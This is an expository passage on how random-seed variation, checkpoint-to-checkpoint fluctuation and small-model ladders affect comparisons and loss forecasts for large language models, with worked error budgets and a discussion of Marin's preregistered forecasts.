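More detailed evidence of larger models becoming alike comes from Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*. They took five of the ten PolyPythias seeds at each size and compared the probabilities that the models gave to every possible next token, at 4,662 positions in ordinary text. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two models with next-token probabilities $p$ and $q$ it is

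$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_x p(x) \log \frac{p(x)}{q(x)},$$

which is zero when the models agree exactly and grows as they disagree.

Training went through four phases. For about the first 16 steps, every model gave nearly equal probability to all tokens, so models trained from different seeds hardly differed. Up to about step 256, the models learned how common each token is and became very similar, because token frequencies are the same whatever the seed. Then, until about step 2,000, they began to use the preceding words and quickly became less alike. After that, they slowly became more alike again. The loss fell throughout, so the models were all getting better at predicting text even as they diverged in the third phase.

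In the last phase, the larger models reconverged faster, while the smallest ended training about as far apart as they had started. The five 410M runs apparently included seed 3, one of the two with a loss spike, so the healthy 410M runs may have agreed even more closely. The BERT copies of Sellam and colleagues also grew apart and then slowly reconverged, but they are all one size, so they can't confirm the effect of size.

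Models converged well on common words and on function words such as "the" and "of", but much less on nouns, verbs and adjectives. On rare tokens they finished further apart than they began. Ordinary text consists largely of common words, so average agreement can improve while the models still differ on the words that carry most of the content.

If two models give nearly the same probabilities in the same contexts, they will have nearly the same loss there and will usually continue ordinary text in similar ways. But small differences add up over a long answer. Suppose the average KL divergence is 0.01 per token, measured with natural logarithms on text that the models write themselves. By Pinsker's inequality, the two models' probabilities of any event differ by at most $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$, which is about 7 percentage points for one token. Over an answer of 200 tokens, the total divergence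 is 2 and the limit rises to 100 points. The models may well still behave alike, but the inequality no longer limits how much they can differ.

Whether a model refuses a request can depend on the first few words of its reply, in a kind of conversation that makes up very little of the test text. A difference between seeds in those words would hardly affect the average. Fehlauer and colleagues found broadly the same phases on BLiMP, a grammar test, so the pattern carries over to at least one task, but their largest models have 410M weights. Their results make it plausible that seeds matter less for much larger models on common text, but don't show how much a refusal rate would vary.

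### When runs fall into two groups

The procedure is most likely to fail at its second step, which summarizes the replicates with one standard deviation. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* that for some abilities, the runs at a given model size form two groups, one that has learned the ability and one that has not. Increasing model size changes the share of runs in each group. A sudden jump between two single runs of different sizes may therefore reflect a gradual change in the probability of learning the ability.

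Their clearest evidence comes from small models trained to add numbers and tested on longer sums than any in training. With 200 seeds at each size, the most common result jumped from failure to success as the models grew, but the share of runs that got more than 20% of the long sums right mostly rose gradually. Under the same training recipe, accuracy rose smoothly with model size for some seeds and suddenly for others.

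Increasing model size can widen or narrow the spread of scores across seeds. In one experiment, models learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fitted both the correct grammatical rule and a shortcut based on word order. On sentences where the two rules give different answers, most three-layer models scored around 70%. Most six-layer models scored 100% and some scored 0%, because the larger models each applied one rule consistently, but not all the same rule.

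The opposite happened on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. Zhao and colleagues took existing 0.5B and 1.5B models, replaced the last attention layer and the output layer with random weights, and trained them further on a mixture with 10% exam data. Some of the 0.5B models failed to learn the answer format and scored near zero, while the rest scored at least 25%, the level expected from guessing. The 1.5B models consistently scored around 25% or higher.

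A power law can't describe this pattern. If a share $q$ of runs succeeds, the two groups' average scores are $d$ points apart, and each group has an internal standard deviation of $\sigma_w$, the variance across replicates is

$$q(1-q)\,d^2 + \sigma_w^2.$$

With groups 100 points apart, the first term alone gives a standard deviation of 30 points when 10% or 90% of runs succeed, and 50 points when half do. If no run succeeds at any small size, the replicates show almost no noise and the fitted curve predicts almost none for the target, even though runs at the target size may succeed about half the time. Even at the small size, ten failures in ten runs don't rule out large seed noise, since they are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 26%.

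Comparing one small run with one large run also often fails to show the direction of such a trend. Suppose 30% of small runs and 60% of large runs acquire a behaviour. The large model has it and the small one lacks it $0.6 \times 0.7 = 42\%$ of the time. The order is reversed $0.3 \times 0.4 = 12\%$ of the time. In the remaining 46%, both runs have the behaviour or both lack it, and the researcher sees no effect of size although the true rate has doubled. More test questions would not help, because they would only establish more firmly whether each run has the behaviour.

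One could instead estimate the share of successful runs at each size and extrapolate that share to the large model. This fits the problem better but requires many runs. Three successes in ten runs are consistent with a true share anywhere from 7% to 65%. A researcher would need about 42 runs at each size to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 30% and 60% at the 5% significance level.

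It is unclear how widely the objection applies, because most of the evidence comes from tiny models and artificial tasks, and the 0.5B and 1.5B experiments restarted only part of each network, so they are not full replicates. Zhao and colleagues found that the distribution of training loss across seeds had a single peak, so their argument does not apply to forecasts of loss. It does apply to continuous measures of ability. On MMLU, the runs still formed separate groups when scored by the probability they assigned to the right answer, so the split was not just an effect of marking answers right or wrong.

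How much a test's average score varies between seeds depends heavily on whether a run that gets one question wrong is more likely to get others wrong. In Jordan's fully trained image classifiers, getting one image wrong barely changed the chance of getting another wrong, so the effects of the seed mostly cancelled in the average. In the grammar experiment, every sentence depended on the same rule, so a run got nearly all of them right or nearly all wrong. A refusal rate could resemble either case. If a model learns thousands of loosely related judgements about what to refuse, its refusal rate should be fairly steady across seeds. If it learns one general habit that only some runs acquire, the replicates could fall into two groups with very different rates, and this might not show up in the small models.

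### An error budget for one comparison

For a score with a single peak, a worked example shows how much seed noise can matter. The numbers are invented. Suppose a smaller model shows an unwanted behaviour on 24% of test questions and a larger model on 31%, with one run of each and 1,000 independent questions for each model. If the two runs have seed noise $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$, the standard error of the difference is

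$$\sqrt{\frac{0.24 \times 0.76 + 0.31 \times 0.69}{1000} + \sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2}.$$

Without the seed terms, the standard error of the difference is 1.99 percentage points. The 7-point difference is then 3.5 standard errors, which looks like strong evidence that model size has an effect. With seed noise of 2 points in each run, the difference is 2.0 standard errors, barely past the usual threshold of 1.96. With 3 points of noise, it is 1.5 standard errors, a result that chance would often produce.

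Giving both models the same questions reduces the first part of the error. As Wang explains, the variance of the difference on a question is

$$\operatorname{Var}(A - B) = \operatorname{Var}(A) + \operatorname{Var}(B) - 2\operatorname{Cov}(A, B),$$

so it shrinks when the same questions tend to trigger the behaviour in both models. Suppose 160 questions trigger it in both, 150 only in the larger model and 80 only in the smaller. The rates are still 31% and 24%, but the item-sampling part of the standard error falls from 1.99 to 1.50 points.

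| Seed noise in each run | Standard error, separate questions | Difference in standard errors | Standard error, same questions | Difference in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.99 points | 3.5 | 1.50 points | 4.7 |
| 2 points | 3.46 points | 2.0 | 3.20 points | 2.2 |
| 3 points | 4.69 points | 1.5 | 4.50 points | 1.6 |

Pairing leaves the seed terms unchanged, so it helps a great deal if seed noise is negligible but very little if seed noise is 3 points. At 3 points, even unlimited questions would bring the difference to only 1.65 standard errors. Training three replicates at each size and testing them on the original 1,000 questions would bring it to about 2.2.

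Seed noise of 2 or 3 points is plausible. *DataDecide* reports standard deviations of up to 2 points between 1B runs for some recipes on most tasks. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a study of fine-tuning, found that variation between seeds was roughly twice the ±3.4 points of sampling error on its 1,000-question test. In the worked example, with separate questions, the conclusion changes when seed noise is about 2.1 points. If the extrapolated seed noise were 1 point, uncertain by a factor of nearly four, the difference could be between 1.2 and 3.5 standard errors.

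## Neighbouring checkpoints as a measure of noise

A developer can see how much a run's scores fluctuate without repeating it by scoring its last few checkpoints, which takes very little compute compared with the run itself. If a model's score moves by a point between one checkpoint and the next, a one-point lead over another model means little. *Signal and Noise* proposes using this movement as a stand-in for seed noise. If the stand-in worked, a developer could estimate the target run's seed noise from that run alone.

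### Signal, noise and their ratio

The method takes the scores $m_1, \dots, m_n$ of a run's last $n$ checkpoints on one test and divides their standard deviation by their mean $\bar m$:

$$\text{noise} = \frac{1}{\bar m}\sqrt{\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(m_i - \bar m)^2}.$$

Signal is the spread between different models trained with similar amounts of computation. If their final scores are $s_1, \dots, s_M$, with mean $\bar s$, then

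$$\text{signal} = \frac{\max_{j,k}|s_j - s_k|}{\bar s}, \qquad \text{signal-to-noise ratio} = \frac{\text{signal}}{\text{noise}}.$$

A high ratio means that scores on a test differ much more between models than one model's score varies between checkpoints. For example, the signal among models trained with similar compute was 0.064 on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and 0.061 on the MMLU exam. But for the 32B model in OLMo 2, a family of open models, the MMLU score varied about five times as much between checkpoints as the TriviaQA score, so the ratio was 27 for TriviaQA and 5 for MMLU.

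Dividing the standard deviation by the mean makes tests with different scales comparable, but the result can mislead when a behaviour is rare. Suppose a model refuses 98% of harmful requests, with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points across checkpoints. The same results give a relative noise of about 0.5% if the developer counts refusals and 25% if it counts failures to refuse. For a safety test, the standard deviation in percentage points is easier to interpret.

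The standard deviation also includes any steady improvement during the window. A score that climbs smoothly by 2 points over 30 checkpoints has a standard deviation of about 0.6 points, even with no random movement.

### The test on 1B models

*Signal and Noise* tested whether checkpoint noise can replace seed noise by training twenty 1B models, ten with different starting weights and ten with different data orders. It averaged each run's last 20 checkpoints, computed the spread between runs on each test, and compared that spread with the test's checkpoint noise. Across tests, the $R^2$ was 0.82 for differences in starting weights, 0.86 for differences in data order, and 0.95 for the comparison with checkpoint-to-checkpoint movement over a whole run.

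These figures show that tests which are noisy in one sense tend to be noisy in the others, but not that the noises are equal in size. If seed noise were three times checkpoint noise on every test, $R^2$ would be exactly 1, and a developer who treated the two as equal would still be wrong by a factor of three. *Signal and Noise* plots the two quantities against each other, including in its appendix, but does not state their ratio, which a developer would need to convert one into the other.

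Some of the agreement probably comes from the tests themselves. Scores on a short test such as HumanEval usually vary more, both between checkpoints and between seeds, than scores on a test with thousands of questions. A low average score also inflates both kinds of relative noise, because each is divided by the mean. The 0.95 is the least surprising of the three results, since the end of a training curve is being compared with the whole curve, which includes it.

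The test covered one model size, and it is unclear whether the relation holds far above 1B. Checkpoint noise changes irregularly with size. In the OLMo 2 family, relative noise on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 15.3% at 1.5B to 2.4% at 32B, partly because larger models score higher and the measure divides by the score. On MMLU, relative noise was 1.0% at 1.5B, 2.3% at 7B, 0.6% at 13B and 1.2% at 32B.

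Nishida, Isonuma and Oda (2025), in *Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining*, looked for a trend in seven models from 150M to 13B, trained mainly on Japanese, English and code. Their measure was the average size of the step from one checkpoint's score to the next,

$$\frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{t=1}^{m-1}|L_{t+1} - L_t|,$$

where $L_t$ is the score at checkpoint $t$ and $m$ is the number of checkpoints. Slow improvement affects this measure less than it affects a standard deviation. Over the last 20% of training, the steps did not consistently shrink as models grew. Individual answers in the 13B model also kept switching between right and wrong long after early training.

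Neither study provides much evidence about safety. The 30 benchmarks in *Signal and Noise* cover knowledge, mathematics and code, so a developer who applies its correlations to refusals or deception assumes that those behaviours vary across seeds and checkpoints as the benchmark scores do.

### Links with rankings and forecasts

Even if checkpoint noise cannot replace seed noise, it can help developers judge whether a test gives reliable results in small experiments. Developers often train two small models on different data and use the better data for the large model. *Signal and Noise* defines decision accuracy as the share of such pairs that keep their order at the larger size. In the *DataDecide* suite, with small models from 60M to 750M parameters and targets of 1B, the signal-to-noise ratio correlated with decision accuracy across tests at $R = 0.79$. Neither signal nor noise alone predicted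 it well. That makes sense, because a test can rank models reliably only if the differences between their scores are large relative to the fluctuation between checkpoints.

Checkpoint noise also correlates with forecast error. The team fitted scaling curves to models from 190M to 3.2B and used them to predict the scores of a 13B model. They then compared the relative error on each test with the relative noise in the 13B run's last 30 checkpoints. The correlation was 0.65 over 30 tasks, so noise accounted for about 43% of the variance in error. If the tasks were independent, the 95% interval would run from about 0.38 to 0.82, but the true uncertainty is larger because several tasks are variants of one another. Relative error and relative noise are also both divided by the model's score, which raises them together on tests where the 13B model does badly.

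Checkpoint noise makes the target's score uncertain, so a forecast with an error smaller than that noise was partly lucky. MMLU, TriviaQA and two other tests all had forecast errors of around 2 to 3% but different amounts of noise. Where the noise is much smaller than the error, the error mostly reflects a fault in the forecast or a difference between runs.

A developer can also use the ratio to choose measurements before the expensive run starts. Replacing right-or-wrong marks with the probability that a model gives to the correct answer, measured in bits per byte, raised the ratio from 1.2 to 7.0 on GSM8K and from 2.0 to 41.8 on MBPP, a programming test. Keeping only the 16 MMLU subjects with the highest ratios raised decision accuracy by 2.6 percentage points. Both changes carry a risk for safety work, because the probability of one reference answer is not the same as what a model does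 when it writes freely, and discarding noisy items could remove the borderline requests on which models are most likely to fail.

### Why checkpoints are not replicates

The score of run $r$ at checkpoint $t$ can be written as

$$m_{r,t} = \mu + a_r + b_{r,t},$$

where $\mu$ is the recipe's average, $a_r$ is the lasting effect of that run's seed, and $b_{r,t}$ is temporary movement. Within one run $a_r$ is the same at every checkpoint, so it cancels when a researcher computes the spread. All 30 checkpoints of the 13B run began from the same starting weights and shared everything that happened before the last 30,000 or so steps. If the seed was unlucky, all 30 scores are low and the spread between them gives no sign of it.

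The two kinds of noise can still rise and fall together from test to test. If small changes in the weights flip many answers on a test, its score will change both with a new seed and after another thousand steps of training. This plausibly explains the high $R^2$ values, but it doesn't determine the ratio between the two kinds of noise.

Successive scores are also correlated, because the weights move only a little between saves. Suppose each score has a correlation of $\rho$ with the next, and the correlation fades by the same factor at every further step. Then $n$ checkpoints carry about as much information on the run's average level as

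$$n_{\text{eff}} \approx n\,\frac{1-\rho}{1+\rho}$$

independent scores. With 30 checkpoints and $\rho = 0.8$, that is $30 \times 0.2 / 1.8$, or about 3.3. (The exact sum for so short a series gives 3.9.) The value of 0.8 is only an illustration, and a developer can estimate the real one from the scores. Even then, the calculation concerns the average level of this run. For the recipe's average, there is still only one run.

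Correlation makes the spread look too small as well, since neighbouring scores have had little time to drift apart. At $\rho = 0.8$, five successive checkpoints show on average about a third of the score's long-run variance, and thirty show about three quarters. Correlation also complicates the 1B test. Averaging 20 checkpoints would leave 22% of the temporary movement in each run's average if the checkpoints were independent, but 59% at $\rho = 0.8$. Some of what the team measured as seed noise may therefore have been leftover checkpoint noise, which would raise the correlation between the two measures.

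*Signal and Noise* assumes that checkpoint scores are independent when it recommends how many to use. As a check, the team drew random subsets from 30 checkpoints of a 7B run. On most tests, the standard deviation of 20 checkpoints came within 20% of the standard deviation of all 30 at least 95% of the time. This overstates how accurate 20 checkpoints are, because each subset contains two thirds of the scores it is compared with. If scores were independent and normally distributed, the standard deviation of 20 of them would fall within 20% of the true value only about 78% of the time, and correlation would lower that further.

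Checkpoint noise also depends on the stage of training. NVIDIA trained the 120B model described in *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) on 25 trillion tokens. After a short warm-up, it held the learning rate constant until 20 trillion tokens, then lowered it over the last five trillion. While the rate was constant, scores were noisy from checkpoint to checkpoint, and a model made by averaging the weights of recent checkpoints beat the latest checkpoint by 2 to 4 points on the average of 12 tests. The gap narrowed as the rate fell, and by the end the two scored nearly the same.

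A likely explanation is that large updates keep moving the weights around a good region, while small updates let them settle near its middle. Lowering the learning rate therefore reduces this temporary movement, but there is no reason to expect it to reduce the differences between runs with different seeds by the same amount. A run's checkpoint noise can be high at 20 trillion tokens and low at 25 trillion while the spread between replicates hardly changes.

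### Three seeds at 3B

*Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* allows a direct comparison at a somewhat larger size. It tested whether a 500-step warm-up on artificial sequences of nested and interleaved brackets improves a model's later training on ordinary text. The team scored each run at six checkpoints, from step 5,000 to step 10,000, and called a gain stable if its mean across those checkpoints exceeded its standard deviation. Most comparisons used one run with the warm-up and one without, but the team repeated its main 3B comparison with three seeds.

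The table shows the gain from the warm-up in each repeat. The last outcome is the loss on a test of recalling a list of nouns from earlier in the text, so a negative change is an improvement. The last column gives a typical value over the three seeds, except for the ten-task average, where the value comes from the first seed.

| Outcome | Change with each seed | Standard deviation across seeds | Standard deviation across checkpoints |
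|---|---|---|---|
| Average of ten tasks | +1.9, +1.9, +1.7 points | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| LAMBADA | +3.1, +3.3, +2.8 points | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| HellaSwag | +3.6, +3.4, +2.7 points | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| BLiMP (grammar) | −0.3, +0.1, +0.9 points | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| Recall loss | −0.073, +0.014, −0.040 | 0.044 | 0.032 |

The checkpoints of the first seed alone would have led to the right conclusion for both the ten-task average and grammar. The gain in the ten-task average was nearly four times its checkpoint deviation, and it held with the other seeds. The change in grammar was well within its checkpoint deviation, and its sign changed from seed to seed.

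On the recall test, however, the improvement with the first seed was three times its checkpoint deviation, so it counted as stable, but the second seed showed a slight deterioration. A researcher with one run of each kind would have had no warning that another seed could reverse the result.

The ratio of the deviation across seeds to the deviation across checkpoints also varied widely between tests. Each seed's result is an average of six checkpoints, so the ratio would be about 0.4 if those checkpoints were independent and the seed had no lasting effect. It was about 0.4 for grammar, lower for LAMBADA, and about 1.4 for HellaSwag and the recall loss. Estimates from three seeds are very rough, as earlier calculations showed, but these figures don't support using one conversion factor for every test.

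A grammar result from the same study shows that a gain can be consistent across checkpoints and still be misleading. Among 1B models trained on a data mixture called OLMo3, the model with the bracket warm-up beat the baseline at all six checkpoints, by 4.1 points on average. This was the only stable grammar gain among the twelve combinations of model size and data. But a control run that warmed up on ordinary text gained 3.7 points over the same baseline. That baseline scored 74.3, while the 500M and 3B baselines on the same data scored 77.3 and 77.6. The simplest explanation is that the 1B baseline run turned out badly. If so, comparing more of its checkpoints would have given the same misleading result.

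### Averaging checkpoints

Averaging across checkpoints reduces the temporary part of the noise. In the bracket study, the grammar change at the final checkpoint had the opposite sign from the six-checkpoint average in six of the twelve combinations. In one 500M comparison, grammar rose by 2.9 points at the final checkpoint but fell by 0.3 points in the six-checkpoint average. For the ten-task average, the final-checkpoint change and the six-checkpoint change never had opposite signs.

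The simplest approach is to average the scores. *Signal and Noise* did this for both the small models and the 1B targets, using bits per byte, and decision accuracy on the 30-task average rose from 68.9% to 71.3%. Averaging the small models' scores also improved forecasts for the 13B model on 20 of 30 tasks. The forecast error on GSM8K fell from 7.5 to 3.9 points, but on HumanEval it rose from 7.7 to 8.9.

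Another approach is to average the weights and test the resulting model, which developers call merging. *WSM* (2025) shows why this resembles lowering the learning rate. Let $\theta_n$ be the weights at an early checkpoint and $g_i$ the total update between saves $i-1$ and $i$, so that $\theta_{n+j} = \theta_n - \sum_{i=1}^{j} g_i$. If the merge gives checkpoint $n+j$ the weight $c_j$, and these weights add up to 1, then

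$$\sum_{j=0}^{k} c_j\,\theta_{n+j} = \theta_n - \sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i\,g_i, \qquad w_i = \sum_{j=i}^{k} c_j.$$

Averaging checkpoints gives later updates less weight, much as a falling learning rate would, because fewer of the checkpoints include them. In an equally weighted average of four checkpoints, the three updates between them count for three quarters, a half and a quarter. The match is not perfect, because a run with a falling learning rate would have followed a different path and computed different updates.

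The more correlated checkpoints are, the less merging them steadies the weights. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2025) calculate in *MaP* that merging $N$ checkpoints divides the variance of the noise in the weights by $N$ if the noise in each is roughly independent. The benefit was less regular in their experiments. They used Kendall's $\tau$ to measure how consistently scores rose during training, where 1 means every later checkpoint scores higher and a value near 0 means the order is random. Merging four checkpoints raised $\tau$ from 0.24 to 0.75 on a reading test called RACE, but merging twelve raised it only to 0.48. On MMLU, merging four lowered $\tau$ from 0.25 to 0.20.

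Nishida and colleagues also found that merging checkpoints made their 13B model's scores higher and steadier. Over the last fifth of training, its overall score was 0.477 ± 0.006 without merging and reached 0.483 ± 0.004 with it. But a merged model is a new set of weights, so a developer who plans to release a single checkpoint still has to test that checkpoint. NVIDIA avoided this problem by choosing a merged model as the base for its later training.

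None of these methods changes the lasting effect of the seed, so checkpoint noise is safer for rejecting a difference than for accepting one. If two models differ by less than their scores routinely move between checkpoints, the difference is not worth explaining. A larger difference may still be due to the seed. In the earlier example, where an unwanted behaviour rose from 24% to 31%, using a checkpoint noise of 0.5 points instead of a true seed noise of 3 points would make the rise look like 3.3 standard errors rather than 1.5.

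The gap could be wider for safety behaviour. Pretraining checkpoints come before safety training, so they miss the seed effects it adds. If a behaviour appears with only some seeds, a run that has it may show it at all of its last 30 checkpoints, and the measured noise would then be close to zero.

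## Forecasting a large run's loss before it is trained

A forecast made from smaller models provides an outside value to compare the target run with, which the run's own checkpoints cannot provide. If the run's loss matches the forecast, that is some evidence that the trend continued to the larger size and that the run was not unusual. Loss is the easiest outcome to forecast because it varies little between replicates.

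### Fitting a ladder and extending it

Forecasters usually describe the loss of a model ladder with a power law plus a floor,

$$\hat L(C) = E + A\,C^{-\alpha},$$

where $C$ is the number of arithmetic operations in training. The floor $E$ is the loss that would remain however much computation the developer used, because nobody can predict text perfectly. With $\alpha = 0.1$, ten times the computation removes about a fifth of the loss above the floor.

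A developer can spend computation on more weights or on more text. Training a model with $N$ weights on $D$ tokens takes about $6ND$ operations, and a common formula gives each quantity its own power law:

$$\hat L(N, D) = E + \frac{P}{N^{a}} + \frac{Q}{D^{b}}.$$

For a fixed budget, raising $N$ shrinks the second term and enlarges the third. Loss is lowest where $aP/N^a = bQ/D^b$. If the developer splits every budget this way, increasing the budget shrinks both terms at the same rate, and the formula reduces to the first curve with $\alpha = ab/(a+b)$, as Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) note in *Small-Scale Experiments*.

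The developer can find the best split by training several model sizes at each of several small budgets and keeping the run with the lowest loss at each budget. These runs form the ladder. The developer then fits $E$, $A$ and $\alpha$ to their losses and reads the predicted loss off the curve at the target's $C$.

An invented example will be useful below. Suppose a ladder has five runs, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale from $3 \times 10^{18}$ to $3 \times 10^{20}$ operations, and the true curve is

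$$L(C) = 1.8 + 1.6\left(\frac{C}{3 \times 10^{18}}\right)^{-0.1}.$$

The loss falls from 3.40 for the smallest run to 2.81 for the largest. The curve gives a loss of 2.37 for a target run with 300 times the computation of the largest run.

### Why the forecast should come first

A power law without a floor, drawn through the first and last runs of this ladder, stays within about 0.02 of the true curve across the ladder, but at the target it gives 2.22 instead of 2.37. A researcher who already knows the target's loss can choose between the two curves, leave out a small run that looks badly tuned, or switch to a different test text. Each choice may be reasonable, but together they can bring a curve close to almost any known answer. A researcher who publishes the forecast first has to make these choices without knowing which will help.

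In 2023, OpenAI reported that it had predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation. Willison (2023) quoted the AI researcher Sam Bowman, who called this kind of precise prediction unusual in the history of software. But OpenAI published the prediction together with the result, so outsiders had to trust that the prediction came first.

Tests on finished models are still useful for comparing fitting methods, because they can cover far more models than preregistered forecasts could. In *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, Choshen, Zhang and Andreas collected results for 485 published models and used them to estimate more than 1,000 scaling laws.

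### Marin's record

The best public record of preregistered loss forecasts comes from Marin, an open project that began at Stanford in 2024 and whose full-time engineers now work for the non-profit Open Athena. The team publishes a predicted loss before its large runs and streams the training logs live.

In 2026, Marin released Delphi, a suite of models with training budgets from $3 \times 10^{18}$ to $10^{23}$ operations. The team fitted a scaling law to the smaller models and preregistered a forecast of the loss of the largest, which has 25 billion weights and trained on 628 billion tokens. The forecast used 1/300 as much computation as the run and came within 0.2% of the final loss. Delphi also includes forecasts of benchmark scores, which require the further step of predicting task performance from loss.

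The next runs trained mixture-of-experts models, which contain many sub-networks (experts) but use only a few for each token, so only a small fraction of their weights is active at once. *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026) reports that a run with 129B weights, 16B of them active, came within 1% of its preregistered loss. *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) reports that a 67B model called Snowball also came within 1% of its target, and that neither run had a loss spike.

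| Run | Weights (active) | Training tokens | Operations | Result against the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest Delphi model | 25B (all) | 628 billion | $10^{23}$ | within 0.2% |
| 129B model | 129B (16B) | 1 trillion | about $10^{23}$ | within 1% |
| Snowball | 67B (2B) | 10 trillion | about $1.2 \times 10^{23}$ | within 1% |

A forecast error stated as a percentage of the total loss looks smaller than it is, because much of the loss is a floor that every model shares. In the invented example, 1% of the target's loss is 0.024, and lowering the loss by that much would take about 50% more computation. An error of 0.2% corresponds to about 9% more. Whether a 1% error is acceptable depends on the decision. It could easily hide a 20% gain from a change to the data, but it would not hide a gain as large as the 129B recipe's theoretical speed-up over Delphi's, which Hall puts at 6.7 times.

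Forecasts like these also assume that training stays stable. An earlier Marin model with 32B weights had loss spikes, and the team had to change its architecture partway through. While preparing for its latest run, the team found a numerical fault that made the size of one set of weights collapse about once in 10,000 steps, in about one run in ten. A smooth curve would not have predicted this collapse. Two mixture-of-experts runs without a spike are encouraging but statistically compatible with a true spike rate of up to 78%.

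### The 535B run

In August 2026, Marin began training a model with 535B weights, 23B of them active. Training it on 18 trillion tokens took about $2.5 \times 10^{24}$ operations by the $6ND$ rule, counting only active weights. This is 25 times as many as the largest Delphi model took. *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (Open Athena, 2026) said that the team had used runs 300 times smaller to publicly predict the model's final loss on Paloma, a fixed collection of texts from many sources. Pretraining finished on 5 November.

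In *Meta Models*, Li and Liu (2026), an outside team, made a rival forecast using TabPFN, an existing model for making predictions from tables of numbers. They gave it the records of four smaller Marin runs and the first five Paloma measurements from the 535B run, which covered 3.84% of training, and froze its forecast on 25 August. On the 14 further measurements that had arrived by 24 September, its mean absolute error was 0.0216, compared with 0.0576 for Marin's official law, which extrapolated the same four smaller runs.

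The outside forecast was more accurate than the official law because it used the five early measurements. Without them, TabPFN's mean error was 0.0788, so the official law did better when both used the same information. The early part of the run also provided a lot of evidence, since 3.84% of 18 trillion tokens is about 690 billion, more than the largest Delphi model was trained on. If an unlucky seed had raised the run's loss from the start, those measurements would have included some of the effect. A forecast that uses them is therefore a good way to predict this particular run, but a weaker test of whether the recipe follows the trend.

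Li and Liu gave a 90% interval, and all 14 measurements fell inside it. If the interval were the right width, 14 independent measurements would all fall inside it about 23% of the time. But neighbouring checkpoints are not independent, so the result is closer to one successful prediction than to 14. Li and Liu also fixed their predictions in advance but settled the scoring rules only after the first two measurements had arrived.

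The comparison stops at 14.61% of training, when the learning rate was still about 87% of its peak on the schedule Dial describes. Loss usually falls further as the rate comes down. A curve that is 0.06 off at that point could be closer or further off at the end, so these 14 points don't show how well either forecast predicted the final loss.

The final loss is also harder to compare with the forecast than it was for Delphi, because the team changed the recipe during the run. Dial's chart of the training loss marks five changes: a new method of passing tokens between chips, an update to the data mixture, a second phase of that mixture, and two extensions of the context length (the amount of text the model reads at once), from about 4,000 tokens to 16,000 and then to 65,000.

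Training loss is a poor measure when the data changes, because some text is easier to predict. Dial notes that Snowball's mixture contained more code, which lowers the training loss, so its loss is not directly comparable with the 129B model's. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points out a similar problem with the pretraining losses OpenAI has published, because scores also depend on the data and on how a developer divides text into tokens. Paloma avoids part of the problem by keeping the test texts the same, but new training data can still raise or lower the Paloma loss, depending on how closely the data resembles those texts.

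Longer contexts give a model more preceding words to predict from, but this can lower the Paloma loss directly only if the test passages are long enough to use them. The extra training on long documents may change how the model handles short ones. The loss also depends on how tokens are passed between chips. Wojdyla (2026) reports in *Expert parallelism at hero scale* that, to save time, the run used a method that dropped 3.4% of the assignments of tokens to experts. Li and Liu scored the forecasts on Paloma losses measured without any dropping. A forecast of the loss with dropping should not be scored on the loss without it, or the reverse.

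If the small runs had gone through the same changes at the same stages, the fitted curve would already include the effects of those changes. But Open Athena expected to keep improving the model as it trained, so it described the forecast as a lower bound on performance. Only a final loss above the prediction would count against such a forecast, because a loss below it could mean either that the improvements worked or that the scaling law was too pessimistic.

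### How small errors grow

Weng (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, describes the basic finding as simple in form, but gives the trickiness of fitting real data a section of its own, with a toy simulation. The invented ladder shows one source of the trouble. If each of its runs has independent seed noise $\sigma_{\text{seed}}$, the standard error of the forecast is roughly

$$\sigma_{\text{seed}}\sqrt{g^{\top}(J^{\top}J)^{-1}g},$$

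where each row of $J$ lists how much the curve at one ladder run moves when $E$, $A$ or $\alpha$ changes slightly, and $g$ lists the same for the target. The table uses a seed noise of 0.005, which lies between the values that Ajroldi and colleagues and Kim and colleagues measured in small models.

| Target's computation, relative to the largest ladder run | Standard error, as a multiple of seed noise | Standard error, if seed noise is 0.005 |
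|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.1 | 0.016 |
| 300 times | 7.8 | 0.039 |
| 10,000 times | 13 | 0.065 |

Noise that hardly matters in a single small run produces an uncertainty of 1.6% in the predicted loss of a run 300 times larger. The loss floor is even harder to estimate, with a standard error of about 0.2. Training more runs at each budget helps, but halving the error takes four times as many runs.

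The forecast depends heavily on the largest runs in the ladder. If the developer drops the largest one and keeps the same target, the standard error doubles to 0.080. *Delphi Midtraining Interactive Scaling* lets users remove budgets from a fit to real results from a later stage of training. Forecasts for the held-out models get worse when users remove the largest of the small budgets, and the fit breaks down as they remove more.

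All of this assumes the small models are well tuned. Lourie and colleagues fitted laws to models with 4M to 34M parameters, checked them on models with 67M to 134M, and tested them on models with 268M. With four hyperparameter configurations per size, no law was visible. With 16, the law was still too noisy to estimate, and with 64 it was clear but extrapolated poorly. They got an accurate law only with 256.

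Small models need this much searching because good settings are rarer for them. At 4M weights, 7.9% of randomly chosen configurations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, and at 134M, 28.1% did. A random search of four configurations would include at least one such setting 28% of the time at the smaller size and 73% of the time at the larger. With little tuning, the smallest models tend to end up furthest from their best achievable loss, which bends the curve. A power law without a floor will then usually fall too steeply and predict too low a loss for the target. A curve with a floor can instead predict too high a loss, if the steep start makes the fitted floor too high. Repeating the badly tuned runs with new seeds would not reveal either error.

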